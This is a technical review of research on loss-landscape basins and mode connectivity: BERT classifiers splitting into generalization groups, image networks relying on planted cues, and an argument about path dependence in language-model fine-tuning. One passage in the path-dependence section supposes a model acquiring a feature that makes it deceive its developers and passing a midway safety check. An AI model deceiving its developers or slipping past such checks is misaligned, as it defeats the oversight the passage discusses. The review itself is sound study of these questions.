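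The groups also differ in MNLI accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 49 of the 9,815 pairs. The group score correlates more strongly with MNLI accuracy (0.74) than with word-overlap accuracy, so the smaller group may simply contain the worse classifiers. Juneja and colleagues reply that the groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI. Classifiers that avoided the clause mistake also tended to have lower MNLI accuracy, which would be odd if general quality explained everything. The 0.74 correlation may be inflated because they measured the gaps and MNLI accuracy on the same validation set. Their reply is reasonable, but half a point is more than twice the typical spread within either group, so MNLI accuracy does partly reflect the difference between the groups.

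### Paraphrases and grammar

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more tasks. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on QQP, in which the classifier decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. The diagnostic test set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, which may change the meaning. They also fine-tuned BERT 48 times on CoLA, a collection of acceptable sentences, such as "Betsy buttered the toast", and unacceptable ones, such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". Its diagnostic sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences.

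The table gives each group's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets. F1 combines the share of true duplicates found with the share of reported duplicates that are correct. MCC is a correlation between predicted and true labels.

| Test | Measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | Accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS, word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
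| QQP, ordinary | F1 | 87.9% (0.1) | 87.2% (0.2) |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 | 43.6% (0.5) | 42.4% (0.4) |
| CoLA, ordinary | MCC | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 |
| CoLA, diagnostic | MCC | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 |

The paraphrase classifiers again formed two groups. The group score correlated with performance on PAWS-QQP (0.64), but the groups differed by only 1.2 points on that dataset, and the score correlated more strongly with performance on ordinary QQP (0.86). Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be what separates these groups.

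The grammar result is weaker still. The correlation was 0.37, and the smaller group has only one classifier, which did better than all the others on the diagnostic sentences. Juneja and colleagues also switched training scripts for this task because the new one produced more pronounced barriers. Of the three tasks, only MNLI shows a large difference in behaviour between groups with several members.

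### Whether longer training changes the group

A classifier in the word-overlap group might just need more training. Juneja and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on the paraphrase task by comparing each classifier's position after 15,000 steps, after 25,000 steps and at the end of training (34,110 steps). Some classifiers near the boundary drifted from the group that did worse on PAWS-QQP into the larger group. Classifiers near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins trap training runs and that a classifier's final strategy is predictable before training ends.

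The first of these checkpoints comes 44 percent of the way through fine-tuning, so the prediction is not very early. The learning rate was also falling steadily by then, which would make the classifiers less likely to change groups even without a barrier. A stronger test would restart training at a high learning rate from a classifier near the centre of its group and check whether it leaves the group. Still, the classifiers moved toward the centres instead of just slowing down, as we would expect if each group had its own minimum.

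### Barriers without a split, and a split without barriers

On MNLI, models separated by a barrier tended to use different strategies, though this difference barely showed in their ordinary test scores. Other results from the same study show that barriers and differences in strategy do not always occur together.

Behaviour varies within a basin. Averaging the weights of two classifiers from the bottom of the HANS ranking substantially lowered their loss on the word-overlap pairs, so the word-overlap basin contains networks with lower loss on those pairs than the trained classifiers. Accuracy did not always improve as well. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1 percent has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, on that pair. At 20 percent the loss is only 1.6, but with two labels the answer is still wrong. Part of the improvement in loss may therefore come from lower confidence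 in wrong answers.

A path of low loss can also connect the two groups. Using the bent paths of Garipov and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues easily joined a word-overlap classifier to a syntax-aware one with nearly constant MNLI loss. But the loss on the HANS diagnostic pairs rose to a peak between the two classifiers.

How training begins affects the barriers more than it affects behaviour. Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With BERT frozen, this first stage has a single minimum, so every run starts the second stage with a similar head. The barriers became much smaller and the clear grouping disappeared, but the distribution of word-overlap accuracy shifted only slightly, so most of the variation in behaviour apparently remained.

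RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but a longer and slightly different pretraining. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI scored roughly 70 to 80 percent on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear groups, yet the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT models. A barrier of that size is therefore not a reliable sign that two classifiers use different strategies.

Connectivity also depends on model size. Juneja and colleagues compared four versions of BERT and found that the smallest, BERT-tiny, gave completely disconnected classifiers, while BERT-large gave completely connected ones. In *Generalization in NLI*, BERT-tiny scored 50 percent on HANS, the same as answering "entailment" every time, with almost no variation between runs. If the BERT-tiny runs of Juneja and colleagues behaved the same way, barriers separated classifiers that shared one crude strategy. BERT-large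 averaged 78 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but over only three runs. Size has a similar effect in pretraining. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models did not.

### Where in BERT the groups differ

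Barriers are measured across the whole network, so they cannot show which layers are responsible. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examined the ten classifiers, from the same 100, that did best on the word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. It used stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers. If the combination still works, the two networks represent their inputs in compatible ways at that depth.

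They joined the layers without an adapter and measured accuracy on MNLI. Almost any combination worked when the join came early. When the first network supplied more than 75 percent of the layers, stitching a good classifier to a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, while combinations within either set lost almost no accuracy. BERT has 12 layers, so the two sets diverge in roughly the last three. Centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure used earlier on the perturbed image classifiers, separated the two sets at the same depth.

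These results also suggest that the two groups are not reordered versions of each other. Juneja and colleagues had tried the matching algorithms of *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, and the best match left the order unchanged. That is weak evidence by itself, because a shared starting point can bias the match. But centered kernel alignment ignores the order of neurons and any rotation, so the difference it detects in the late layers is a difference in what the networks represent.

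Brown and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' early layers compute generally useful features and that only the final layers determine the strategy. It is unsurprising that the early layers are similar, since every classifier was fine-tuned from the same BERT. They also scored the stitched networks on MNLI, where both sets of classifiers do well. Scoring them on HANS would show more directly whether the final layers determine the strategy. A correlation of 0.67 is also too weak to support their summary of the earlier work, that dividing the classifiers by HANS accuracy is essentially the same as dividing them by connectivity.

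### Newer models

*The Butterfly Effect*, a more recent study, repeated parts of this experiment by measuring barriers between fine-tuned copies of MultiBERT, a later reproduction of BERT with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copies fine-tuned from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers, although Juneja and colleagues had suggested, based on RoBERTa, that longer pretraining might remove the split into basins. In some cases, longer pretraining also made OLMo, a newer language model, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between copies had little or no correlation with the barrier between them. The study used no diagnostic test set, so it cannot show whether the separated copies had learned different strategies.

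*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two fine-tuning runs of a text encoder that started from the same released weights and saw the same examples. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points along the line between them, within the two-point limit of the branching experiments. The two endpoints disagreed on 8.3 percent of decisions, and the network halfway between them disagreed with each on between 4 and 5 percent, so behaviour changed gradually along the line. In a second pair, trained on examples with randomized names, both runs learned to handle swapped names, and accuracy on swapped names stayed between 82 and 86 percent along the line. This fits the finding that classifiers with the same strategy connect. Because neither run lacked the skill, the comparison does not test whether a barrier would separate runs that have it from runs that don't.

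Papers also differ on how large a barrier must be to separate two basins. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports barriers between specialized language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts each weight change to a low-rank matrix. The barriers grew with training but stayed below 0.35, which the paper takes as a sign that the models had not left the pretrained basin. Juneja and colleagues divided BERT's MNLI classifiers into two basins based on gaps less than half that size. The losses come from different tasks and are not strictly comparable, but the number of basins clearly depends on the threshold.

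McCoy and colleagues had also conjectured that classifiers would vary even more if each began from a separately pretrained BERT. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tests a similar idea with Pythia, a family of language models that includes ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, differing only in the seed. After the same fine-tuning on facts about invented people and places, the models answered questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent for models with 160 million weights and from 30 to 54 percent for those with 410 million. The researchers then fine-tuned the worst of the smaller models again while training its internal representation to match a strong model's at layer 10, and its accuracy rose from 22 to 40 percent. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence than a correlation would be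 that differences in internal representation cause some of the differences in behaviour between seeds.

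## Image classifiers that rely on different cues

The BERT classifiers split into groups by chance, so researchers had to work out afterwards what each group had learned. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) used the training data to create the difference deliberately. They marked photographs with a cue that revealed the label, so that some networks learned to use the cue while others had to recognize the object. They then looked for low-loss paths between the two kinds of network.

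### Similarity as shared invariance

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes to the input's underlying attributes. They treat each image as the product of a list of independent attributes, z₁ to z_m, such as the object's shape and the background. A unit intervention changes one attribute and keeps the others, for example by moving an airplane from the sky to a field of grass. A network θ is invariant to attribute i on a dataset D if giving that attribute random values leaves the average loss the same:

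L(θ; D) = E_a[L(θ; D with zᵢ set to a)]

Let I(θ) be the set of attributes for which this holds. Then θ₁ and θ₂ are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

Suppose one network identifies airplanes by their shape and another by the blue sky behind them. Both may label every ordinary test photograph correctly. But changing the background raises only the second network's loss, and changing the shape raises only the first's, so the two are dissimilar under the definition, which covers which cues a network uses but not how it processes them.

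### A box that gives away the label

The main dataset was CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three-pixel box added to some of the images. The position of the box depended on the image's class, so a network could predict the label from the position alone. The researchers varied the share of training images with a box, up to 100 percent. A box is much simpler to detect than an object such as a cat, and gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias.

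They made two other datasets. In the one based on CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In the other, called Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 photograph was joined to a Fashion-MNIST clothing picture with the same class number.

Four versions of the test images served as diagnostic test sets. The table shows how two extreme kinds of network would respond to each.

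| Test condition | Change to the image | Network that reads only the box | Network that reads only the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | None | Correct | Correct |
| Cue removed | No box | Has nothing to go on | Correct |
| Cue randomized | Box in a random position | Usually wrong | Correct |
| Image randomized | Another object behind the same box, with the box's label counted as correct | Correct | Usually wrong |

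Many of the trained networks fell between these extremes. If only 60 percent of the training images have a box, a network must also learn to recognize objects, but it can still rely on the box whenever there is one.

### Curved paths but no straight ones

For the main comparison, Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with boxes and others on the original images. Both kinds do well on images with boxes, because a network that has never seen a box ignores it. The researchers then searched for a curve between each pair of the form

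γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two trained networks and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights, trained so that networks along the curve have a low loss.

They found such curves easily. Accuracy fell on the straight line between the same networks, even after they reordered the neurons by activation matching. The networks along the curves responded differently to the altered test images, so the mechanism changed while the loss stayed low. The bent path between the two groups of BERT classifiers had behaved similarly.

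The barriers on the straight lines between these networks may not come entirely from the difference in cues. The networks had ordinary widths, and at those widths alignment often leaves a barrier even between networks trained on identical data, as *REPAIR* found for ResNet-18 before correcting for lost variance. Lubana and colleagues compared only pairs that relied on different cues. Comparing two separately trained networks that both relied on the object would have shown how much of the barrier the difference in cues causes.

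A smaller experiment in the same paper does include that control. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on artificial data with two attributes, either of which determined the label. A single threshold on the simple attribute separates the classes, but the classes alternate along the complex attribute, so a network needs several thresholds to separate them. A network trained with both attributes used only the simple one. Randomizing the complex attribute left its loss unchanged, while randomizing the simple one made the loss about 20 times as large.

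Networks that used the same attribute were linearly connected, though those that used the complex attribute needed reordering first. A barrier remained between networks that used different attributes, even after reordering. This result is cleaner evidence that a difference in mechanism can cause a barrier, but it comes from very small networks and artificial data.

### Which way the implication runs

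Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss networks cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. The conjecture does not imply that linearly connected networks are always mechanistically similar.

| | Linearly connected after alignment | Not linearly connected after any alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same invariances | Possible under both claims | Impossible if the conjecture is true |
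| Different invariances | Impossible if the converse is true | Possible under both claims |

If the conjecture is true, a barrier that no alignment can remove is a sign that two training runs learned different mechanisms. But a low barrier is not a sign that they learned the same mechanism, because that inference requires the converse of the conjecture.

The 2023 paper does not claim the converse and gives exceptions to it. Any two exact solutions of a linear system y = Wx can be averaged, even if they rely on different parts of the input, because the average of two correct outputs is also correct. The earlier pair of linear networks that read x₁ and x₂ in separate hidden units is another exception.

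Lubana and colleagues consider such cases mainly theoretical. They argue that networks relying on different cues can be connected only if the cues are about equally simple, and that gradient descent would then learn both anyway. The exception could still occur if one network were trained on data where only one of the cues predicts the label, because it would use that cue alone and its invariances would differ from those of a network that uses both.

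Other papers differ on which direction the conjecture runs and how firmly it is established. An earlier workshop paper, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022), stated the converse, that "linearly-connected modes are mechanistically similar". Zhou and colleagues cite the 2023 study as having verified that mechanistically dissimilar models cannot be linearly connected, which is also the converse. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) gives the direction correctly but describes the conjecture as proved. A more careful recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats a barrier as a sign that mechanisms differ and adds that the absence of one does not guarantee that they are the same.

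### A theorem about the converse

Some of the confusion may come from the 2023 paper's own appendix, which proves a theorem for a network that averages N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

If two such networks fit every training example exactly and the loss stays at zero along the line between them, the output for each example must be constant along that line. Lubana and colleagues use this to argue that each unit must be active on the same examples in both networks. They then argue that networks relying on attributes of different complexity have units active on different shares of the examples, so no reordering of the units can match them. They conclude that such networks cannot be linearly connected.

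This theorem derives a barrier from different mechanisms, so it supports a case of the conjecture's converse, although the paper presents it as verifying the conjecture. Verifying the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same invariances have matching patterns of activity. The appendix compares the share of units that are active on each example, but equal shares don't guarantee matching patterns. Suppose two networks each have two units and receive the same two examples. In network A, the first unit is active on both examples and the second on neither. In network B, each unit is active on a different example. Half the units are active on each example in both networks, yet no reordering of the units makes the patterns match.

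The proof also doesn't cover units whose input is exactly zero. Suppose the first half of A's units fit the labels using one attribute, and the second half have zero weights. In B, the first half have zero weights, and the second half fit the labels using another attribute. In a mixture with a share α of A, the first half contributes αy and the second half contributes (1 − α)y. These add up to the correct label y, so the loss is zero along the whole line however different the two attributes are. Training may rarely produce units whose input is exactly zero, but the very wide networks trained with weight decay came close.

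### Evidence for and against each claim

The conjecture is false if it covers every possible pair of networks. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that compute the same function everywhere on a square. The two respond identically to any change that keeps the input inside the square, yet no reordering of their hidden units connects them linearly. Lubana and colleagues avoid this counterexample by focusing on solutions that SGD finds.

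They also argue that permutation is the only symmetry likely to matter for such solutions. Rescaling layers, for instance, can create the unbounded barriers that Zhao and colleagues derived, but training reaches only a tiny fraction of the rescaled versions. That argument is reasonable for image classifiers of this kind, but it does not extend to transformers, where Theus and colleagues had to rotate the residual stream to remove the barrier.

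Trained networks provide some evidence against the conjecture but do not clearly refute it. The RoBERTa classifiers in the study by Juneja and colleagues had barriers between them but did not split clearly into groups. A supporter of the conjecture could reply that a better alignment exists, or that the classifiers differ in some untested attribute. As with the permutation conjecture, a failed search therefore cannot disprove this one.

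Evidence is also mixed on whether networks in the same basin compute similar functions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) compares ordinary ensembles, whose members come from separate basins, with ensembles drawn from one basin. Ensembles performed worse the more closely connected their members were, which suggests that networks in the same basin tend to make more similar errors. But the gap narrowed when the single-basin members were also trained to reproduce the outputs of networks in other basins (distillation). A single basin can therefore contain more varied functions than ordinary training usually finds there.

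This result is more directly about the functions networks compute than about their mechanisms. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), a study of how distillation changes a network's internal structure, cites evidence that a student network may reproduce its teacher's predictions using different mechanisms.

### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

Lubana and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can stop a network from relying on the box. They took networks trained on images with boxes, fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without any, and measured accuracy along the line from each original network to its fine-tuned version.

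With a small or medium learning rate, the two versions were linearly connected on images with boxes. They also responded similarly to all the altered images, so the fine-tuned network still relied on the box when one was present. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier between the two versions, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

The exception was a network whose training images had all contained a box. For this network, even a small learning rate produced both a barrier and a change in behaviour. It had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to develop a new mechanism.

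A failed alignment is less likely to affect these comparisons, because each pair shares all the training before fine-tuning. Connectivity and behaviour also changed together, as both the conjecture and its converse predict. However, a larger learning rate usually moves a network further from its starting point, which could produce both a barrier and a new mechanism even if neither depends on the other. The case in which every training image had a box is some evidence against this explanation, because the barrier appeared even at a small learning rate.

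Training on clean data may leave an unwanted shortcut in place, because images without boxes provide little training signal to remove a network's response to boxes. The curved paths show that there is a low-loss route to a network that ignores the box, but gentle fine-tuning did not follow one. Di Carlo and colleagues found that training noise can push networks back from the middle of such a path, which may partly explain why, although nobody measured that effect in these networks.

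### Creating a barrier on purpose

If networks separated by a barrier use different mechanisms, then forcing a barrier to form should change a network's mechanism. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a network θ_C that relies on the cue, and trains a new network θ to minimize

L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K)L_invariance

where K is the number of classes. The terms are:

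- L_clean is the ordinary loss of θ on a small set of images without the cue.
- L_barrier is the average of |1 − L(mixture)|, where the mixtures are random points on the line between θ and θ_C and L is their loss on images with the cue.
- L_invariance compares the network's average internal representation of each class with and without the cue, just before the final layer, and adds up the squared distances.

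The barrier term pulls the loss on the line toward 1. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a network gives to the correct class is about 37 percent. Without such a target, training could raise the loss on the line indefinitely.

The researchers set aside 2,500 training images without boxes for fine-tuning. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60 percent of the original training images had a box. Last-layer retraining updates only the final layer.

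| Method | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| The same, without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| Training from scratch on the 2,500 images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.69% |

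After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still relied on the box. Its accuracy fell to 23.6 percent when the box moved at random, and it gave the box's label to 83.4 percent of images that showed a different object. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, moving the box barely changed the network's accuracy, and the network gave a misleading box's label about as often as chance would predict. The method lowered accuracy on images without a box by only 1.6 percentage points.

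On CIFAR-10, either added term alone provides much of the improvement in accuracy. With a randomized box, accuracy was 69.3 percent without the barrier term and 68.8 percent without the invariance term. The barrier term matters more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a randomized cue was 36.4 percent with the full method but 17.5 percent without that term. The CIFAR-100 network still used the cue after training with the full method, since its accuracy was 65.0 percent with the cue and 42.7 percent without it.

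A barrier also does not determine what the new mechanism will be. On Dominoes, with the cue in 80 percent of the training images, networks trained without the invariance term scored 71.3 percent when the cue was absent but 20.1 percent when it was present. They still relied on the cue, but had learned to avoid the label associated with it.

The method is useful evidence for the conjecture because the researchers deliberately created barriers and then observed a change in mechanism. But the barrier term may also have changed the mechanism more directly. About 8 percent of the mixtures it samples along the whole line fall in the tenth of the line nearest to the new network, where it penalizes the network for having a very low loss on images with the cue. That penalty would discourage the network from using the cue even if barriers had no general connection to mechanisms.

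### The same invariances with different workings

Whether two networks count as mechanistically similar depends on which attributes the experimenter changes. The four test conditions can distinguish networks that use the box from networks that use the photograph, but not networks that use different cues within the photograph, such as the animal's shape, its fur, or the background.

The definition also doesn't account for how strongly a network relies on an attribute. When 90 percent of the original images had a box, accuracy with a randomized box after ordinary fine-tuning was 49.6 percent at a learning rate of 0.01 and 15.3 percent at 0.001. Both networks did worse when the box or the photograph changed, so neither was invariant to either attribute. They are therefore mechanistically similar under a strict reading of the definition, although one relied on the box far more than the other.

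Testing one attribute at a time can also miss a mechanism. Suppose an image contains three cues, each sufficient to determine the label, and a network predicts the label that most of the cues indicate. Changing any one cue leaves the other two in agreement, so the network appears invariant to all three. Changing two cues together makes it fail. Lubana and colleagues state that a network invariant to each of two changes must also be invariant to both at once. Their proof assumes that each change leaves the network's predictions the same on every input, including images already altered, but their definition of invariance compares only average losses on the original dataset and on versions with one attribute changed.

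Even networks that give the same output on every possible input can work differently inside. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this in networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but transforms the hidden layer.

Suppose two networks each output their two inputs unchanged. One copies the inputs into its hidden layer. The other multiplies the first input by 10 in the hidden layer and divides it by 10 in the output layer. In the first network, the hidden representations of (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. In the second, they are (10, 0) and (10, 1), less than 6 degrees apart. The networks have the same invariances, but their hidden layers differ greatly in which inputs they represent as similar. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made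 the hidden representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant without affecting the output.

Trained networks may have less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues proved that when a network has the smallest total squared weights of any solution, the training data fully determine how similar its hidden representations of any two training inputs are. Weight decay favours small weights, so it may push separate runs toward the same representations. The researchers also found that a network must use task-specific representations to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to be robust to noise in its inputs.

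Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face can compute the same function with different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that begin by representing each number as a point on a circle. The Clock method adds the two angles. The Pizza method averages the two points and finds the line through the centre on which the average lies. For example, angles of 10 and 50 degrees have the same sum as angles of 0 and 60 degrees, and both pairs have an average on the 30-degree line. The method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention. Two networks that add perfectly respond identically to every change of input, so testing whether they share invariances cannot show whether they use the same method.

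It is also debatable whether the Clock and Pizza methods are different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. On this account, the networks share an abstract algorithm but differ in the details. Barez and colleagues note that an algorithm can also persist within a single training run while the components that carry it out change. Shared invariance is a sensible standard for predicting how networks will respond to known changes in their inputs, but it is too coarse for judging whether an explanation of one network's internal workings applies to another.

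### Whether basins correspond to algorithms

Participants in a discussion on an AI safety forum also disagree about what counts as the same algorithm. The opening post, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, challenges the idea that a network first descends into a basin for one algorithm and later moves to a basin for another.

The post's argument comes from grokking, the long delay between memorizing the training sums and learning to add. Nanda and colleagues found that the parts of the network responsible for general addition start to form almost immediately, while memorization still determines nearly all the outputs. The network is therefore building two algorithms at once, though the training loss mostly reflects only one. The post suggests imagining two basins added together, with the wider one hiding the other. It leaves open whether this applies beyond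 grokking, since the networks in those experiments are very large for their tasks and language models are not.

One commenter replied that points in the same basin do correspond to the same algorithm if "the same algorithm" is defined strictly. In this view, networks in one basin must share their intermediate representations and be related by internal symmetries, and each new piece of internal circuitry moves a network to a different basin. A network would therefore pass through dozens of basins or more before it finishes grokking.

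The post and the commenter use the word "basin" differently. In the post, it means a broad region visible in the training loss, and the grokking evidence is a good reason to doubt that such a region contains only one algorithm. The commenter's basins contain one algorithm by definition, so a flat loss along the line between two networks would not be enough to place them in the same basin. One would first have to compare their internal representations, which connectivity was supposed to make unnecessary. The grokking evidence also comes from different times in a single run, so it does not show whether the finished networks from two runs would share an algorithm.

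Another participant objected that the studies by Lubana et al. and Juneja et al. had found that models share a basin if and only if they have similar structure and generalize similarly. That statement combines the conjecture with its converse. Others replied that the results concern straight lines, since curved paths can join networks with different mechanisms. They added that training is unlikely to follow a straight line.

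A commenter in the discussion also pointed out a problem in the 2023 paper by Lubana and colleagues. Its proof that a low-loss path always joins mechanistically dissimilar networks, if they are large enough, relies on the theorem by Şimşek and colleagues about adding one neuron per layer. That theorem assumes the smallest sufficient network has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons, which excludes the case of several distinct mechanisms. The commenter thought that a 2019 theorem by Nguyen, which the paper also cites, does support the claim, but only for a network with a hidden layer of two neurons per training example, or 100,000 neurons for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The objection does not affect the curved paths in the experiments, which the researchers found by direct search.

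## An inference from connectivity to path dependence in language models

In the Alignment Forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk (then a PhD student at University College London) uses results on connectivity to argue that supervised fine-tuning of the largest language models is probably path-dependent. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired output. If it is path-dependent, runs that differ only in their random seed would produce models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

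### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A training process that always produces linearly connected models is roughly path-independent.
2. Linearly connected models use similar mechanisms.
3. Models pretrained close to convergence, the point where further training stops helping, fine-tune to similar mechanisms. Models pretrained less fully do not.
4. The largest language models stop far short of convergence, because their developers have enough text to use each piece only once.

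Kirk calls the inferences speculative, describes the post as "Written in about two hours, but thought about for longer", and adds that experiments could test its hypotheses.

The proposed explanation is that a pretrained model contains many features that could help with a new task. Many combinations of them fit the fine-tuning data equally well but generalize differently. After longer pretraining, one set of features is likely to be clearly the most predictive, so every fine-tuning run uses it.

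The conclusion follows directly from the last two premises. The other two are needed to treat the studies Kirk cites as evidence about mechanisms, because most of those studies measured barriers or averaged weights.

### What path dependence would mean for safety

An earlier forum discussion of path dependence used diagrams of the features a network acquires as it trains. The table describes three of them.

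| Pattern | Course of training | Value of a check midway |
|---|---|---|
| Low path dependence | Runs learn features A and B in different orders, but all end with both | Differences between runs at this stage will disappear |
| High path dependence | A leads to C and B leads to D, and no run can have both C and D | Finding C or D predicts the final model |
| Low path dependence after a late change | Runs first split between C and D, then a new component E destroys both | Finding C or D is misleading |

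Suppose C makes a model accept correction and D makes it deceive its developers. If path dependence is high, developers could test for D midway through training and abandon the runs that have it, or intervene early to favour C. If E appears late, a model can pass the midway test and then lose the property that made it safe.

Measuring barriers between finished models cannot distinguish the two patterns of low path dependence, because all runs end up alike in both. Telling them apart also requires comparing checkpoints from earlier in training.

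Kirk concludes that if fine-tuning is path-dependent, developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its training recipe and may have to inspect its internal workings. They would also have a varied set of models to choose from. They could instead pretrain closer to convergence to make fine-tuning more consistent, but in Kirk's view every run might then reach the same bad outcome, which would be harder to change.

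### Connected models with different behaviour

Kirk cites the experiments on image cues and on BERT to support the claim that connected models use similar mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues argued mainly for the reverse implication, that networks must use different mechanisms if no alignment can connect them. The BERT study did find that connected classifiers tended to generalize alike, but behaviour still varied within each connected group.

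This mistake weakens the argument's hopeful claim, that thoroughly pretrained models will fine-tune to the same mechanism, more than its warning about the largest models. The warning infers different mechanisms from barriers, an implication that Lubana and colleagues did defend. That inference is also uncertain. For example, the BERT-tiny classifiers may all have relied on one crude strategy, yet barriers separated them.

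Large language models can be connected and still behave differently. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, interpolated between base models, which continue a text, and the instruction-following versions that developers had made from them. For four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the instruction-following version to the base model. There was no barrier, even though the extra training was meant to change how the models respond to users.

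The premise about path independence has the same weakness. If every pair of runs is connected, the runs share a basin on the data used to measure the loss, but whether they share an outcome depends on which behaviour one cares about.

### What successful averaging shows

Kirk also relies on results from model souping, which means fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model and averaging their weights. In those results, souping did not improve BERT very consistently and was slightly more reliable for T5, which had longer pretraining. It also worked for RoBERTa, even when the copies trained on different datasets for the same task. Kirk takes larger gains from averaging as a sign of connectivity, and therefore of path independence.

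A weight average that performs well shows that the models are compatible at one point in weight space, but not that the loss is low along every line between them.

An improvement from averaging also requires the models to differ. Suppose the output is a linear function of the weights, so that averaging the weights of two models averages their predictions, f₁ and f₂. For a target y, the squared error of the averaged model is

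½(f₁ − y)² + ½(f₂ − y)² − ¼(f₁ − f₂)²

The first two terms are the average error of the original models, and the last is the gain from averaging. If the target is 1 and the models predict 0.8 and 1.2, each has an error of 0.04, but the average of their predictions has no error. If both predict 1.2, averaging does not reduce the error. Real networks are not linear in their weights, but the same reasoning applies approximately when their weights are close together. Large gains from averaging are therefore evidence that the runs reached compatible but different solutions.

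Developers sometimes average models because they behave differently, so successful averaging is not clear evidence that two models behave alike. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes an instruction-following model with a "thinking" model and uses linear connectivity to justify the mixture. Failed averaging is not clear evidence of different behavior either, since a barrier can separate two models that behave alike.

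### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent

The premise about pretraining rests largely on a comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. Kirk reads the study by Juneja and colleagues as showing that fine-tuned RoBERTa models are linearly connected. In that study, the RoBERTa models did not form clear groups, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT models. RoBERTa was also trained on more data than BERT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer pretraining.

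Kirk's other evidence is also indirect. One study found that later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce connected models, but, as Kirk points out, it trained only one pair of models per experiment. Another project trained between 3 and 10 reward models, which score a language model's outputs, and improved performance by keeping the best. This shows that seeds affected the scores, but not how pretraining contributed.

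Thaman's student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, tested the premise with two seeds each of BERT and of two sizes of RoBERTa. The convexity gap between seeds shrank more during fine-tuning for RoBERTa, by 0.60 on MNLI compared with 0.49 for BERT. But Thaman also measured an "improved" gap, the largest convexity gap on any stretch of the line. This should equal the ordinary convexity gap, which already covers every stretch, yet BERT's improved gap shrank by only 0.39. The measurement error is therefore about 0.10, nearly as large as the 0.11 difference between BERT and RoBERTa.

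*The Butterfly Effect* contains a much better test, because it compares checkpoints from the same pretraining run. A later checkpoint is closer to convergence than an earlier one by any definition of convergence. The paper fine-tunes MultiBERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the last equivalent to about 100 passes through the data. For each checkpoint, it perturbs one of two copies, as in its ResNet-20 experiments, and averages the barriers over two runs.

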